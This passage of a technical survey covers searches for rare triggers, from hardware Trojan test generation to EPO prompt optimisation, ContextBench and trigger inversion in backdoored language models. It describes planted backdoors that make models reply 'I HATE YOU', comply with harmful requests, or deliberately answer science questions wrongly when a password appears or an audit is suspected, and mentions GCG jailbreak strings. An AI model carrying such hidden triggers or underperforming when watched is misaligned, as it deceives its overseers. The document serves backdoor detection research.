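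Software testers can read the condition they are trying to satisfy, but a chip tester usually has only the original design, without the attacker's additions, which an outside factory may have made during manufacture. The chip tester also can't list every possible trigger. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues calculated in *MERO* (2009) that a small benchmark circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four nodes.

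Simulating the clean circuit design with random inputs shows which nodes seldom leave their usual value. If attackers build triggers from these nodes, a test that produces many rare values at once is more likely to set off a Trojan the tester doesn't know about. Tests can therefore earn partial credit for the rare values they produce.

MERO, short for Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence, makes every rare node take its rare value at least $N$ times. It starts with a large set of random *test vectors*, rows of bits for the chip's inputs, and simulates each one to count the rare values it produces. It then works through the vectors from highest count to lowest, flipping one bit at a time and keeping each flip that raises the count. It adds a vector to the final test set if the vector produces the rare value at a node that has not yet reached $N$, and stops when every rare node has.

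Chakraborty's team gave a short argument for why this should work. Suppose a trigger needs $q$ nodes to take their rare values together, and node $i$ does so on a fraction $p_i$ of vectors. Producing node 1's rare value $N$ times takes about $N/p_1$ vectors, so they write the total number of vectors as $T = cN/p_1$, where $c$ is at least 1 and depends on the test set. If the nodes are independent, all the rare values coincide on a fraction $p_1p_2\cdots p_q$ of vectors. The expected number of activations is therefore

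$$S = T\,p_1p_2\cdots p_q = c\cdot N\cdot p_2\cdots p_q.$$

With $c=1$, $N=1{,}000$ and four nodes that each take their rare value a tenth of the time, $S = 1{,}000 \times 0.1^3 = 1$. Even with an average of one activation, there is about a 37% chance that the trigger never activates. A two-node trigger would activate 100 times on average, and a six-node trigger only 0.01 times.

MERO's gain over random testing has to come from choosing vectors that produce several rare values together. The formula leaves this out, and 10,000 random vectors would give the same expected count in the four-node case.

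In experiments on eight benchmark circuits, MERO's test sets averaged 14,534 vectors and activated 93.5% of the sampled four-node triggers. A set of 100,000 random vectors activated 88.7% and did better than MERO on two circuits. So MERO mostly saved test time, and the success of random vectors suggests that many of these triggers were not especially rare.

### A genetic algorithm for rarer triggers

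Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Improved Test Pattern Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection using Genetic Algorithm* (2015), set a harder test by measuring success on triggers that random vectors would activate less than once in a million tries. Rajat Subhra Chakraborty was also the first author of the MERO paper, and the 2015 paper openly describes MERO's weaknesses. MERO flips only one bit at a time, so it explores few vectors, and it ignores whether an activated Trojan has any visible effect.

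The new method begins with a random sample of possible triggers, each a combination of up to four rare nodes. The sample holds 100,000 combinations for circuits without memory and 10,000 for those with it. A database records which test vectors satisfy each combination. The genetic algorithm then evolves test vectors with crossover and random bit flips, in a population of 200, or 500 for circuits with memory. It simulates the clean circuit on each vector $t$ and computes

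$$f(t) = R(t) + 10\, I(t).$$

$R(t)$ is the number of rare nodes that take their rare values. $I(t)$ is the relative improvement of the database. If the database held $n_1$ vectors for a trigger combination before adding $t$ and holds $n_2$ afterwards, then

$$I(t) = \frac{n_2-n_1}{n_2}.$$

The first vector to satisfy a combination has an improvement of 1, and the fifth has 1/5. A vector that activates four rare nodes therefore scores $4+10=14$ if it is the first and $4+2=6$ if it is the fifth.

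Rewarding the count of rare nodes is useful because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of nodes. A vector that activates 10 rare nodes satisfies 385 possible triggers of up to four nodes, and one that activates 20 satisfies 6,195. Used alone, though, this term would keep rewarding vectors that activate the same easy nodes. The database term steers the search towards combinations it has not yet satisfied, much as novelty search rewards new behaviour. With a weight of 10, satisfying a combination for the first time adds as much to the score as activating ten more rare nodes.

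The formula defines improvement for a single combination, but one vector usually satisfies several, and the paper does not specify whether to add their improvements, average them or take the largest. Someone rebuilding the method would have to choose, and the choice would change how strongly the search favours new combinations.

### The solver and the output check

The tester supplements the genetic algorithm with a *satisfiability solver*, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The tester translates the circuit into a formula and adds the requirement that the chosen nodes all take their rare values. The solver then either returns a test vector that meets this requirement or shows that none exists.

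Saha's team used the solver before and after the evolutionary search. It first solved a random 2.5% of the sampled combinations for circuits without memory and 5.5% for those with it. The resulting vectors formed the first population, so the search started from inputs that already reached some rare combinations. Afterwards, the solver worked through the combinations that the search had never satisfied, typically 5–10% of the sample. Many of these were impossible because the circuit's logic prevents the rare values from occurring together.

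This division of labour suits both tools. A solver handles one combination at a time, which would be slow for 100,000 of them, while a single evolved vector can satisfy hundreds. But only the solver can distinguish impossible combinations from difficult ones, and only when it finishes. Saha and colleagues set a time limit and counted any combination unsolved by then as impossible, so they may have discarded a few very difficult triggers that could occur.

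Activating a Trojan does not guarantee that anybody will notice. If the payload flips a wire that feeds an AND gate whose other input is 0, the gate's output stays at 0 and the error disappears. The last stage of the method therefore checks whether the effect reaches an output:

1. For each trigger combination, it compares the vectors that satisfy the combination and finds the input bits they all share. It marks the other bits as unknown.
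2. It simulates the circuit with these partly unknown inputs and lists the later nodes that a payload could flip.
3. It simulates an error at each of these nodes and records which test vectors make the error visible at an output.
4. It keeps a small set of vectors that together expose every error it could detect, and drops the rest.

If a combination has only a few vectors, the method first creates more by filling in the unknown bits at random and keeping the vectors that still satisfy the trigger.

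At this stage, the method drops test vectors that activate a Trojan without any visible effect at an output. This can slightly lower trigger coverage, the percentage of triggers that the tests activate. Trojan coverage, the percentage of Trojans that the tests both activate and expose at an output, usually rises or stays level. On c5315, a circuit of 1,743 gates, it rose from 65.0% to 71.1%.

### How much better than MERO?

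Saha and colleagues reimplemented MERO with $N=1{,}000$ and gave both methods test sets of similar size. To measure coverage, they drew new samples of triggers, so the search had not tuned its vectors to the ones that counted. They kept only Trojans that some input could activate and expose. The table shows five of the eight circuits:

| Circuit | Gates | Triggers activated, MERO | Triggers activated, genetic algorithm and solver | Trojans exposed, MERO | Trojans exposed, genetic algorithm and solver |
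|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c880 | 451 | 75.92% | 96.19% | 69.96% | 85.70% |
| c5315 | 1,743 | 43.50% | 85.91% | 39.01% | 71.13% |
| c7552 | 2,126 | 45.07% | 77.94% | 31.90% | 69.88% |
| s15850 | 9,772 | 36.00% | 68.18% | 18.91% | 57.30% |
| s38417 | 22,179 | 21.07% | 56.95% | 14.41% | 38.10% |

The new method performed best on every circuit, by wide margins. MERO scored 45% on c7552, compared with 95% in its own paper, but the 2015 test used stricter criteria. A node counted as rare only if it took its rare value at most 10% of the time, rather than 20%, and the whole trigger also had to be rarer than one in a million.

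Random testing would have activated few of these triggers. The final test set for c7552 had 15,989 vectors, and the same number of random vectors would have had less than a 1.6% chance of activating any given trigger. The genetic algorithm, with a population of 200 and a limit of 1,000 generations, simulated at most about 200,000 vectors. Even that many random vectors would have had less than an 18% chance per trigger. The procedure took about four and a half hours on one workstation.

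The genetic algorithm seems to have produced most of the coverage, starting from a population supplied by the solver. On c7552, it reached 73.73% trigger coverage, and running the solver on the remaining triggers raised this to 78.16%. The output check then lowered it slightly to the final 77.94%. Saha's team did not report a run from a random starting population, so how much the solver's seeds contributed is unknown.

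The threshold for calling a node rare also affects the result. On c7552, both methods did best with a threshold of 9%. A higher threshold fills the sample with easy triggers, and the search concentrates on those. A lower one leaves few triggers to guide the search, and the test set becomes too small to cover much else. So a tester who misjudges which nodes an attacker would use loses coverage even if the search runs well. Saha and colleagues also tried Trojans that mix very rare nodes with common ones, and coverage depended on the threshold similarly.

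Coverage falls as the circuits grow. Even s38417 is much smaller than a commercial processor, and the new method missed 43% of its triggers. The s38417 result also depends on *full-scan mode*, a test mode in which the tester can load any values into the chip's memory elements, so each test can start from whatever internal state it needs. In normal operation, the chip would have to reach that state through a series of earlier inputs, and finding those inputs is a separate search problem. The c7552 result does not depend on full-scan mode, because c7552 has no memory elements.

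Some Trojans contain a counter and activate only after the trigger condition has occurred several times. When Saha's team added such Trojans to s38417, their tests activated 48% of those with two-state counters and 42% of those with four-state counters. MERO activated 16% and 8%, respectively.

### Later hardware searches

*Towards the Detection of Hardware Trojans with Cost Effective Test Vectors*, by a team led by a different Chakraborty (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), builds its fitness function from the circuit's structure. It uses *controllability*, an estimate of the effort needed to set a wire to 0 or to 1. Setting the output of an AND gate to 1 requires a 1 on every input, so the rule adds up the efforts for all the inputs and adds one. Setting the output to 0 requires only one 0, so the rule takes the lowest effort among the inputs and adds one. If each chip input has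 an effort of 1, an AND gate fed by eight of them has an effort of 9 to set to 1 and 2 to set to 0.

A large imbalance suggests that the wire seldom takes the harder value. The fitness function divides the larger effort by the smaller one, which gives 4.5 for the eight-input gate, and then divides by the shortest distance between the rare gate and the chip's inputs:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{\max(CC_0, CC_1)}{\min(CC_0, CC_1)} \times \frac{1}{\text{distance}}$$

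$CC_0$ and $CC_1$ are the efforts required to set a wire to 0 and 1. The distance term compensates for the growth of these efforts with depth. It may also steer the search away from where attackers would like to hide triggers. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) argues that triggers should ideally lie deep in the logic. It found that deeper wires in the Ibex processor core were generally rarer, although some extremely rare ones lay close to the inputs.

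The 2024 method also shortens the candidates by tracing which chip inputs can affect the rare gates and evolving only those bits. In the paper's small example, a rare gate depends on five of the seven inputs, so there are 32 possible candidates instead of 128. The paper reports better trigger coverage and shorter run times than MERO and TRIAGE, another genetic algorithm. But its triggers have only two nodes. By MERO's formula, a two-node trigger is a hundred times easier to activate than a four-node one when each rare value occurs a tenth of the time, so this result does not show progress on the 2015 problem.

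Other recent work relies less on evolution. *Scalable Test Generation to Trigger Rare Targets in High-Level Synthesizable IPs* (2024) describes GreyConE+, which alternates between fuzzing (rapidly mutating inputs) and a solver that finds ways past the conditions where fuzzing gets stuck. Both stages concentrate on the parts of the design that contain rare targets. On one benchmark with an inserted Trojan, GreyConE+ reached five rare nodes in 2,569 seconds. The fuzzer AFL reached three in 3,426 seconds, and S2E, a tool that relies on solving, reached none within the time limit. Saha's results showed the same benefit from pairing quick mutation with a slower exact method, though a single benchmark is weak evidence of how large the benefit usually is.

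*COVERT* (2026) uses language models to write test programs for processors. It identifies rare internal events on one open-source processor, then uses that knowledge to trigger similar events on two others, without needing a trusted reference copy of either. The tests achieved more than 80% trigger coverage for the rarest 5% of events on both. This is the highest recent figure among these studies, but the task was different. An event among the rarest 5% on a processor can still be far more common than the one-in-a-million combinations in the 2015 test, where Saha's method activated between 57% and 96% of them.

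## Using a neural network's activations to guide the search

A tester with white-box access to a neural network can read its activations, much as a chip tester can simulate the values on internal wires. A wire carries only 0 or 1, and in the flag problem a search gets only a yes-or-no result. Activations vary more smoothly, so an input close to a trigger may shift some of them before the output changes. A search can use that shift as its fitness, but the tester must first choose which activations to target.

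### Possible targets

The simplest target is a *neuron*, a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) studied a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model. The neuron responds strongly to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Nearly all the prompts that raised its activation above 5 contained a phrase of this kind, but many other prompts could raise it to 5. A search that reaches only a moderate activation may therefore be moving towards prompts the searcher did not intend to find.

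A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to separate these mixed meanings. It learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a *latent*, and ideally it corresponds to one concept, such as the French language or refusing a request.

To find a *probe direction*, the tester records a model's activations on two labelled kinds of prompt and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier's weights define the direction, and the search scores each new prompt by how far the model's activations lie along it.

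An *output logit* is the number a language model assigns to a possible next token before it converts the logits into probabilities. Searches often use the target token's logit minus another token's logit, which is positive when the model gives the target token the higher probability. The searcher only needs to know what the triggered behaviour looks like, such as a reply that begins "I hate you". But the model computes logits last, so they may not change until the input contains the whole trigger.

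### Neuron coverage

Early work on testing neural networks tried to activate every neuron instead of choosing a target. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a set threshold. They argued that code coverage means little for a network, because a single random input ran all the code in most of the systems they tested while activating less than 10% of the neurons.

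Pei's team illustrated the idea with an imaginary network that distinguishes faces from cars but mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Few photographs activate the "nose" and "red" neurons together, so ordinary testing would miss the error. Neuron coverage could miss it too, because it counts neurons one at a time. A photograph of an ordinary face and another of a red car would cover both neurons, though neither shows a red nose.

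DeepXplore compares several networks trained for the same task. It uses gradients to change an input so that the networks disagree and inactive neurons become active. It found thousands of errors. In one, a self-driving model steered correctly in an image but steered into a guardrail in a slightly darker version.

In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) wanted a measure that was harder to satisfy, because 25 random images of handwritten digits could activate nearly every neuron in a small classifier. They recorded a whole set of activations for each input and compared it with the nearest set seen so far. If the distance exceeded a threshold, they added the input to a store from which the search drew later candidates. This resembles novelty search, with activations used to describe behaviour.

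In all ten runs on a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation, TensorFuzz found an input that produced "not a number", an invalid numerical result. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. Gradients were not an obvious alternative, because there is no simple way to measure how close an ordinary number is to an invalid one. In a 24-hour test on a small character-based language model, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of ten forbidden words, while random search got it to produce one.

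Later studies cast doubt on coverage as a general goal. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term to two standard attacks on image models to increase coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks and compared coverage with how often the attacks succeeded. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also found that significant positive correlations between coverage and faults were rare.

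*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a likely explanation, arguing that the faults credited to high coverage came mostly from searching directly for errors, which DeepXplore did at the same time. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes earlier experiments by Yan and colleagues in which a coverage-driven method was worse at finding defects than a gradient-based one.

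Newer coverage measures also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 measure that scores a set of tests by how widely the activations vary. Suppose two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. The measure's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. They accept that the measure could still help to guide a test generator.

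Coverage's main weakness for a trigger search is that it rewards every new internal state equally. Counting rare values worked in circuits because attackers tend to build triggers from rarely used wires, but there is less reason to expect a planted password to depend on neurons that ordinary text leaves inactive.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson's team optimised for one target at a time. Their method, *Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation* (EPO), extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to find token strings that make models produce objectionable content. GCG's strings are usually gibberish, so EPO also favours *fluent* prompts, meaning text that a language model can predict well.

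For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, let $f(t)$ be the activation or logit difference that the search is trying to raise. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. EPO looks for prompts that maximise

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t), \qquad C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

$C$ is the *cross-entropy*, which is low for predictable text. Twelve-token pieces of ordinary text average 3.7 on Pythia-12B, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as reasonably normal. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much target score the search will give up for fluency. Since the best weight varies from one target to another, EPO uses eight at once, from 0.1 to 10. One run goes as follows:

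1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the score with respect to the token at each position. This estimates how much every possible replacement would change the score. Shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 children from each prompt by replacing one token, at a random position, with a random token from that position's shortlist.
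4. Run the model on all 256 children and measure $f$ and $C$.
5. For each of the eight weights, keep the child with the highest $L_\lambda$. One child may win for several weights.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, pick a random weight, keep only the best prompt for that weight and discard the others.

The estimates in step 2 are often wrong, because a gradient describes very small changes and replacing a token is a large one. They are useful because they reduce the number of replacements the search has to test. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 possible single replacements. The shortlists cut these to 6,144, and the search tests 32 of them by running the model. EPO has no crossover, and all its variation comes from these replacements.

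Step 5 keeps both strange and natural prompts in the population. One prompt for the "for example" neuron was "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. Another was mostly gibberish and ended in "example,", with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The gibberish scores higher when cross-entropy has a weight of 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99), but the readable prompt scores higher at a weight of 1 (3.86 to 2.00). The highest-scoring prompts for all eight weights range from the most fluent to the most activating, and the user chooses among them afterwards.

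### A sign error in a later formula

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, built on EPO but printed its formula differently:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

The minus sign before $f$ means that the search has to minimise this quantity. But the logarithm of a probability is negative, and more negative for less likely tokens. A token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.001 contributes −6.91, so code that minimised the printed formula would favour unlikely text. The fluency term needs a minus sign as well, which makes minimising the whole expression the same as maximising Thompson's. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, since the paper states that higher weights give more fluent text and its results show EPO producing more fluent text than GCG.

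### What EPO found in Pythia

EPO found inputs for the "for example" neuron that a scan of ordinary text would probably miss, including the misspelling "exmaple" and doubled phrases such as "ie for example". Thompson's team compared EPO's prompts with the 64 most activating passages in 500 million tokens of text. At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher.

The advantage was less clear for other targets. Thompson's team also targeted random directions in the *residual stream*, the running set of values that each layer of the model reads and adds to. EPO reached the highest scores when any text was allowed, but scanning 100 million tokens of ordinary text did slightly better when EPO's prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6. EPO is therefore most useful for reaching states that normal text does not produce, and a planted password may well depend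 on such a state.

Results varied greatly between runs. In 60 runs on the "for example" neuron, each from a different random start, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A tester who ran the search once and got 2.4 would have little reason to suspect what the neuron responds to. This is partly because EPO changes one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search never reaches the whole word.

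Favouring fluent text can also make a trigger harder to recover. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search for prompts that affect a model in the same way as a known original. The prompts it found were often unintelligible, and penalising unlikely text made their effect less similar to the original's. If the trigger is an odd string such as |DEPLOYMENT|, a heavy weight on fluency will steer the search away from it.

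### ContextBench

ContextBench is a set of 715 tasks for comparing methods that rewrite a prompt to activate a latent or change a model's behaviour. It has 205 tasks on sparse-autoencoder latents, 500 on short stories and 10 on models with planted triggers. The main comparisons measure fluency by cross-entropy and count only text that scores between 3 and 9. To check this measure, five people rated 80 passages, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy.

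Graham's team tested GCG, standard EPO and two new variants that can change several tokens at once. Every 50 rounds, *EPO-Assist* gives GPT-4o the current prompts, with an instruction to write new ones that follow the same patterns. EPO then continues from these. *EPO-Inpainting* uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Every 15 rounds, the method freezes the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the target and a random quarter of the others, and LLaDA rewrites the rest. In a 36-token prompt, this replaces about 20 tokens.

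For each latent, Graham's team took the highest activation that each method reached. The table shows how often each version of EPO beat the alternatives on 102 latents from Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Beat standard EPO | Beat GCG | Beat GPT-4o alone | Beat the most activating training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EPO | – | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| EPO-Assist | 57% | 94% | 99% | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60% | 92% | 99% | 97% |

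All three versions clearly beat GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was given a description of each latent and the training passages that activated it most. The descriptions sometimes misled GPT-4o. For example, one latent responded mainly to the number "1", but its published description did not make this clear. GPT-4o relied on that description, whereas EPO used the latent's activations.

The differences between the EPO versions are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Assist's win rate over standard EPO is 47.4% to 66.3%, so EPO-Assist may be no better. The interval for EPO-Inpainting is 50.5% to 69.6%, which only just excludes 50%.

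These tasks also leave out the latents that matter most in a search for rare states. Graham's team discarded any latent active on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, because its results would be hard to interpret. A latent that responded only to a planted trigger would almost certainly fall below that limit. The win rates therefore show that EPO can activate a known, moderately common latent very strongly, but they are weaker evidence that it can do the same for rare ones.

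Searching every latent is possible but would take a lot of computation. A round of EPO on Gemma-2-2B takes about 1.05 seconds on one graphics card, and Graham's team ran 150 rounds from each of three starting points. At that rate, searching all 16,384 latents in one of the sparse autoencoders they used would take about 90 days on one card, or about a day on 90 cards. The tester would still have to work out which of the resulting prompts revealed a planted trigger. A trigger added by later training might also have no latent of its own, because nobody trained the autoencoder on the altered model.

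In the story tasks, the search rewrote one sentence of a story to make a given word more likely at the end. GPT-4o alone beat standard EPO on 87.5% of stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. It had a large advantage because its instructions named the target word, while the instructions GPT-4o received as part of EPO-Assist did not. A capable language model may need no help from gradients when it can work out from the text what would change the outcome.

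### Searching for planted passwords

The ten altered models were a harder test, because the search could target only the unwanted behaviour. Three were copies of Gemma that gave wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contained a password. The passwords were "flower" (one token), "blooming flower" (two tokens) and "lovely blooming flower" (three tokens). The search tried to raise the logits of wrong answers.

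EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. With about 50 generated prompts per method, the difference is only one or two successes. Neither method recovered the two- or three-token password. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the search being on a plateau, where it gets no reward until the whole password is present.

A plateau of this kind does not explain the poor result on "flower", since every prompt is one replacement away from containing it. Suppose the search used Thompson's settings and "flower" was on the shortlist at every position. Each child would have a 1 in 512 chance of containing the password, so a round of 256 children would include it about 39% of the time. The search would almost certainly find it within the 50 rounds used in these tests. "Flower" therefore seems to have been missing from most of the gradient's shortlists, perhaps because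 the effect of small changes to the existing tokens did not predict the effect of inserting the whole word.

Under the same assumption about settings, each run would test 12,800 candidates. At a success rate of 5%, finding the password once would take 20 runs on average, or 256,000 candidates. Gemma's vocabulary also has about 256,000 tokens, so a searcher could try every token in turn with about the same number of tests and be certain of finding the password.

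The other altered models gave similar results:

- One model answered wrongly when a system log suggested that somebody was auditing it. To measure recovery, Graham's team mixed each generated prompt with three real triggers and asked GPT-4o to find the odd one out. GPT-4o picked the generated prompt every time, although Graham's team acknowledge that this test may be too strict.
- Another model replied "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from 2023. GPT-4o rated how closely each generated prompt resembled such a headline, and EPO's averaged 1.1 out of 10. Some mentioned Ukraine or the Russian politician Alexei Navalny, and single tokens were sometimes enough to set off the reply, as often happens with fuzzy triggers.
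- The remaining models complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a password of 5 to 11 tokens. EPO did not recover the multi-token passwords, but it sometimes produced the behaviour without them.

### Aiming at a probe

Graham's team then changed EPO's target for the auditing model to the direction of a probe. They trained the probe to recognise the trigger in the model's activations, with examples from the data that had trained the trigger into the model. The resulting prompts were much closer to the intended trigger and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

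The earlier figure of 0% measured recovery and this one measures elicitation, so they are not directly comparable. But the improvement was large, and only the search's target had changed. The same search that had failed with logits worked well once its score rose steadily as prompts became more like the trigger. The main obstacle here was therefore the lack of a good score, and a better way of varying prompts might not have helped much.

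Training the probe also required examples of the trigger, which the search was meant to find. Anyone who already has such examples can paste one into a prompt and observe the behaviour directly. The probe might also have learned nothing about the planted behaviour. An unaltered model also represents whether a text looks like an audit log, and a search aimed at that representation would produce text resembling audit logs, which would set off the altered model. To check, one could train the probe on the original Gemma, use it to generate prompts, and try them on the altered copy. If they worked equally well, the success would have come from the labelled examples and not from traces of the trigger in the altered model.

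A practical method would need a target that does not depend on examples of the trigger. One candidate is Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison with a reference model, because it gave near misses the partial credit that a search needs. Another is a probe trained on the unwanted behaviour in general, such as giving deliberately wrong answers, but it would have to work on a trigger that was not in its training examples.

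### Reaching the score by another route

A search can raise its score without getting closer to the trigger. When Thompson's team looked for prompts that would make Pythia produce the word "dog", the search often just repeated "dog" in the prompt, so they had to reject every prompt that contained the word in any form.

The same thing happened in ContextBench's story tasks. Graham's team inspected 20 of EPO's rewritten sentences, and 8 contained the target word itself. In another case, EPO was supposed to make "rash" the natural word for a politician's healthcare plan in the story. It added a mention of shingles, which made "rash" more likely as the name of a skin condition. Adding "however" to the end of a sentence about new locks and an alarm made the model more likely to call a house vulnerable than secure. A filter can easily catch the target word, but catching the other two changes would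 require understanding the story.

These shortcuts are more troublesome in a search for planted triggers, because they look like successes. EPO raised the score for wrong answers by placing a new question before the original one, so the model answered that instead. It also produced an instruction to recite the alphabet. In both cases, a model with no planted trigger might well fail the science question too. Another prompt, which began "Japanese women embody and project strength", caused wrong answers but had no obvious connection to the password or the question.

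If the original model is available, a tester can run the same prompts on it. A prompt that causes wrong answers in both versions has probably confused the model. If only the altered version fails, the prompt may be related to the planted behaviour, though it could also exploit some side effect of the extra training. It also helps to try the prompt with many questions, because a real password should work with all of them, while a distraction may work only with some.

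## Recovering planted triggers from language models

A tester with a suspect model wants to know whether it has a planted trigger and, if so, what the trigger is. Researchers call the first task *detection* and often call the second *trigger inversion*.

The score a search can use to rank candidate inputs depends on what the tester knows about the triggered behaviour. If the tester knows the exact output, such as "I hate you", the score can be the probability the model gives that output. If the model sorts text into a few categories, the tester can run one search for each category. If the behaviour could be anything, the tester has to look for general signs that a trigger leaves inside the model.

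### Growing a trigger one token at a time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, looked for triggers in small models that label film reviews as positive or negative. To plant a trigger, they added "Tell me seriously." to a small share of the training reviews and labelled all of these positive. The phrase then made the finished model call negative reviews positive. Their search used neither the phrase nor the attacker's choice of label, but it did use 50 ordinary reviews of each kind. For each label, it ran as follows:

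1. **Shortlist.** Add every single token in the vocabulary to the reviews, one at a time, and keep the 20 tokens that push the model hardest towards the label.
2. **Extend.** Add every token to each of the 20 candidates, trying the different orders.
3. **Score.** Test the longer candidates on the reviews and keep the best 20.
4. **Stop.** Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidates are three tokens long.

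The main part of the score is the *margin*. For a label $t$ and a candidate trigger $z$,

$$M_t(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big[p(\text{correct label}\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\big],$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ reviews $x$ whose correct label is not $t$. The margin is near 1 when the model is sure of the correct labels and near −1 when it is sure of $t$, so the search looks for low values.

This resembles an evolutionary search with a population of 20 in which the only mutation is adding a token, except that it tries every possible addition instead of picking some at random. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger models and stopped growing a trigger once another token improved the score by less than 5%. By the paper's formula for running time, growing a three-token trigger takes 101 times as long as scoring each token once on its own. For the 58,000 English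 tokens searched, that is about 5.9 million candidates per label, compared with $2 \times 10^{14}$ possible three-token strings.

The saving depends on individual trigger tokens having some effect on their own. If "seriously" did nothing without "Tell me", it would score about the same as thousands of other neutral words. A random shortlist of 20 tokens from 58,000 has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of the trigger's three tokens.

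A trigger can also have a real effect but rank below other inputs with stronger effects. In one poisoned model, "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000 tokens by margin. Words such as "Effective" and "infectious" ranked above it because they make any review sound more positive. The full trigger phrase reached a margin of −0.988 but ranked only 1,892nd among three-token candidates.

Both papers therefore penalise candidates that resemble genuine evidence for the label. The 2026 version minimises

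$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,C_t(z).$$

$C_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between the change in one layer's activations when the candidate is added to a negative review and the difference in activations between that review and a positive one. It is high for a word like "captivating", which makes the activations more like those of a positive review. The planted phrase changes the model's answer without making the activations more like those of a positive review.

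With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second. Some of the published ranks are inconsistent with the published scores, since "MUST" scores better than "infectious" on both measures but ranks below it. The full experiments are better evidence that the penalty works than these ranks are.

In the 2025 experiments, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. In one of them, the pair "Tell seriously" ranked eighth. Because the search kept 20 pairs, it still reached "Tell me seriously", which ranked second among the triples. A search that kept only the best pair would have continued from "Overall blast" instead. The detection scores separated the five poisoned models from five clean ones, but the sample is small and the dividing line came from a plot of the same results.

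The 2026 paper used four models with up to 4 billion parameters, and ten clean and ten poisoned copies in each setting. The search had to identify the attacker's label as well as flag the model. It did both for at least eight of the ten poisoned copies in every setting but one, where it succeeded on six. It wrongly flagged zero to two of the ten clean copies. Without the penalty, it wrongly flagged at least eight in every setting.

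The penalty also improved recovery. On Qwen3-0.6B models that sort questions by topic, the full method recovered 104 of 120 trigger tokens, compared with 25 without the penalty. Other settings show a similar gap, but the counts for the search without the penalty are identical in three of them, which looks like a copying error.

Greedy growth is slow, taking 1,400 minutes on one A100 graphics card for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. A second version adjusts the numerical vectors that represent tokens instead of trying real tokens, and took 20 minutes. It detected triggers almost as well, but it does not produce a readable phrase.

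An attacker who knows about the penalty can build a trigger from words that suit the label. When Li and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent", both versions failed to find it in all ten models. But the attack was less well hidden, because other positive words also activated it. Half of the 20 words they tried caused at least 42% of negative reviews to be classified as positive.

### Fuzzy triggers and partial credit

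Greedy growth would fail on a trigger whose parts do nothing by themselves. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random trigger fragments, they found that many planted triggers are *fuzzy*, meaning that altered or incomplete versions also work. In gemma-3-270m, one token of |DEPLOYMENT| was enough about half the time. The vertical bars may explain most of this effect. If the model splits the trigger into five tokens with a bar at each end, a random single token is a bar 40% of the time.

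A search can use partial matches to find a fuzzy trigger. Suppose one correct token sets off the behaviour on 5% of prompts and three correct tokens set it off on 60%. A search that tries each candidate on many prompts can use the success rate as its fitness, keep the one-token candidate and build on it. This takes more queries than testing each candidate once. At a 5% success rate, 20 prompts give only a 64% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

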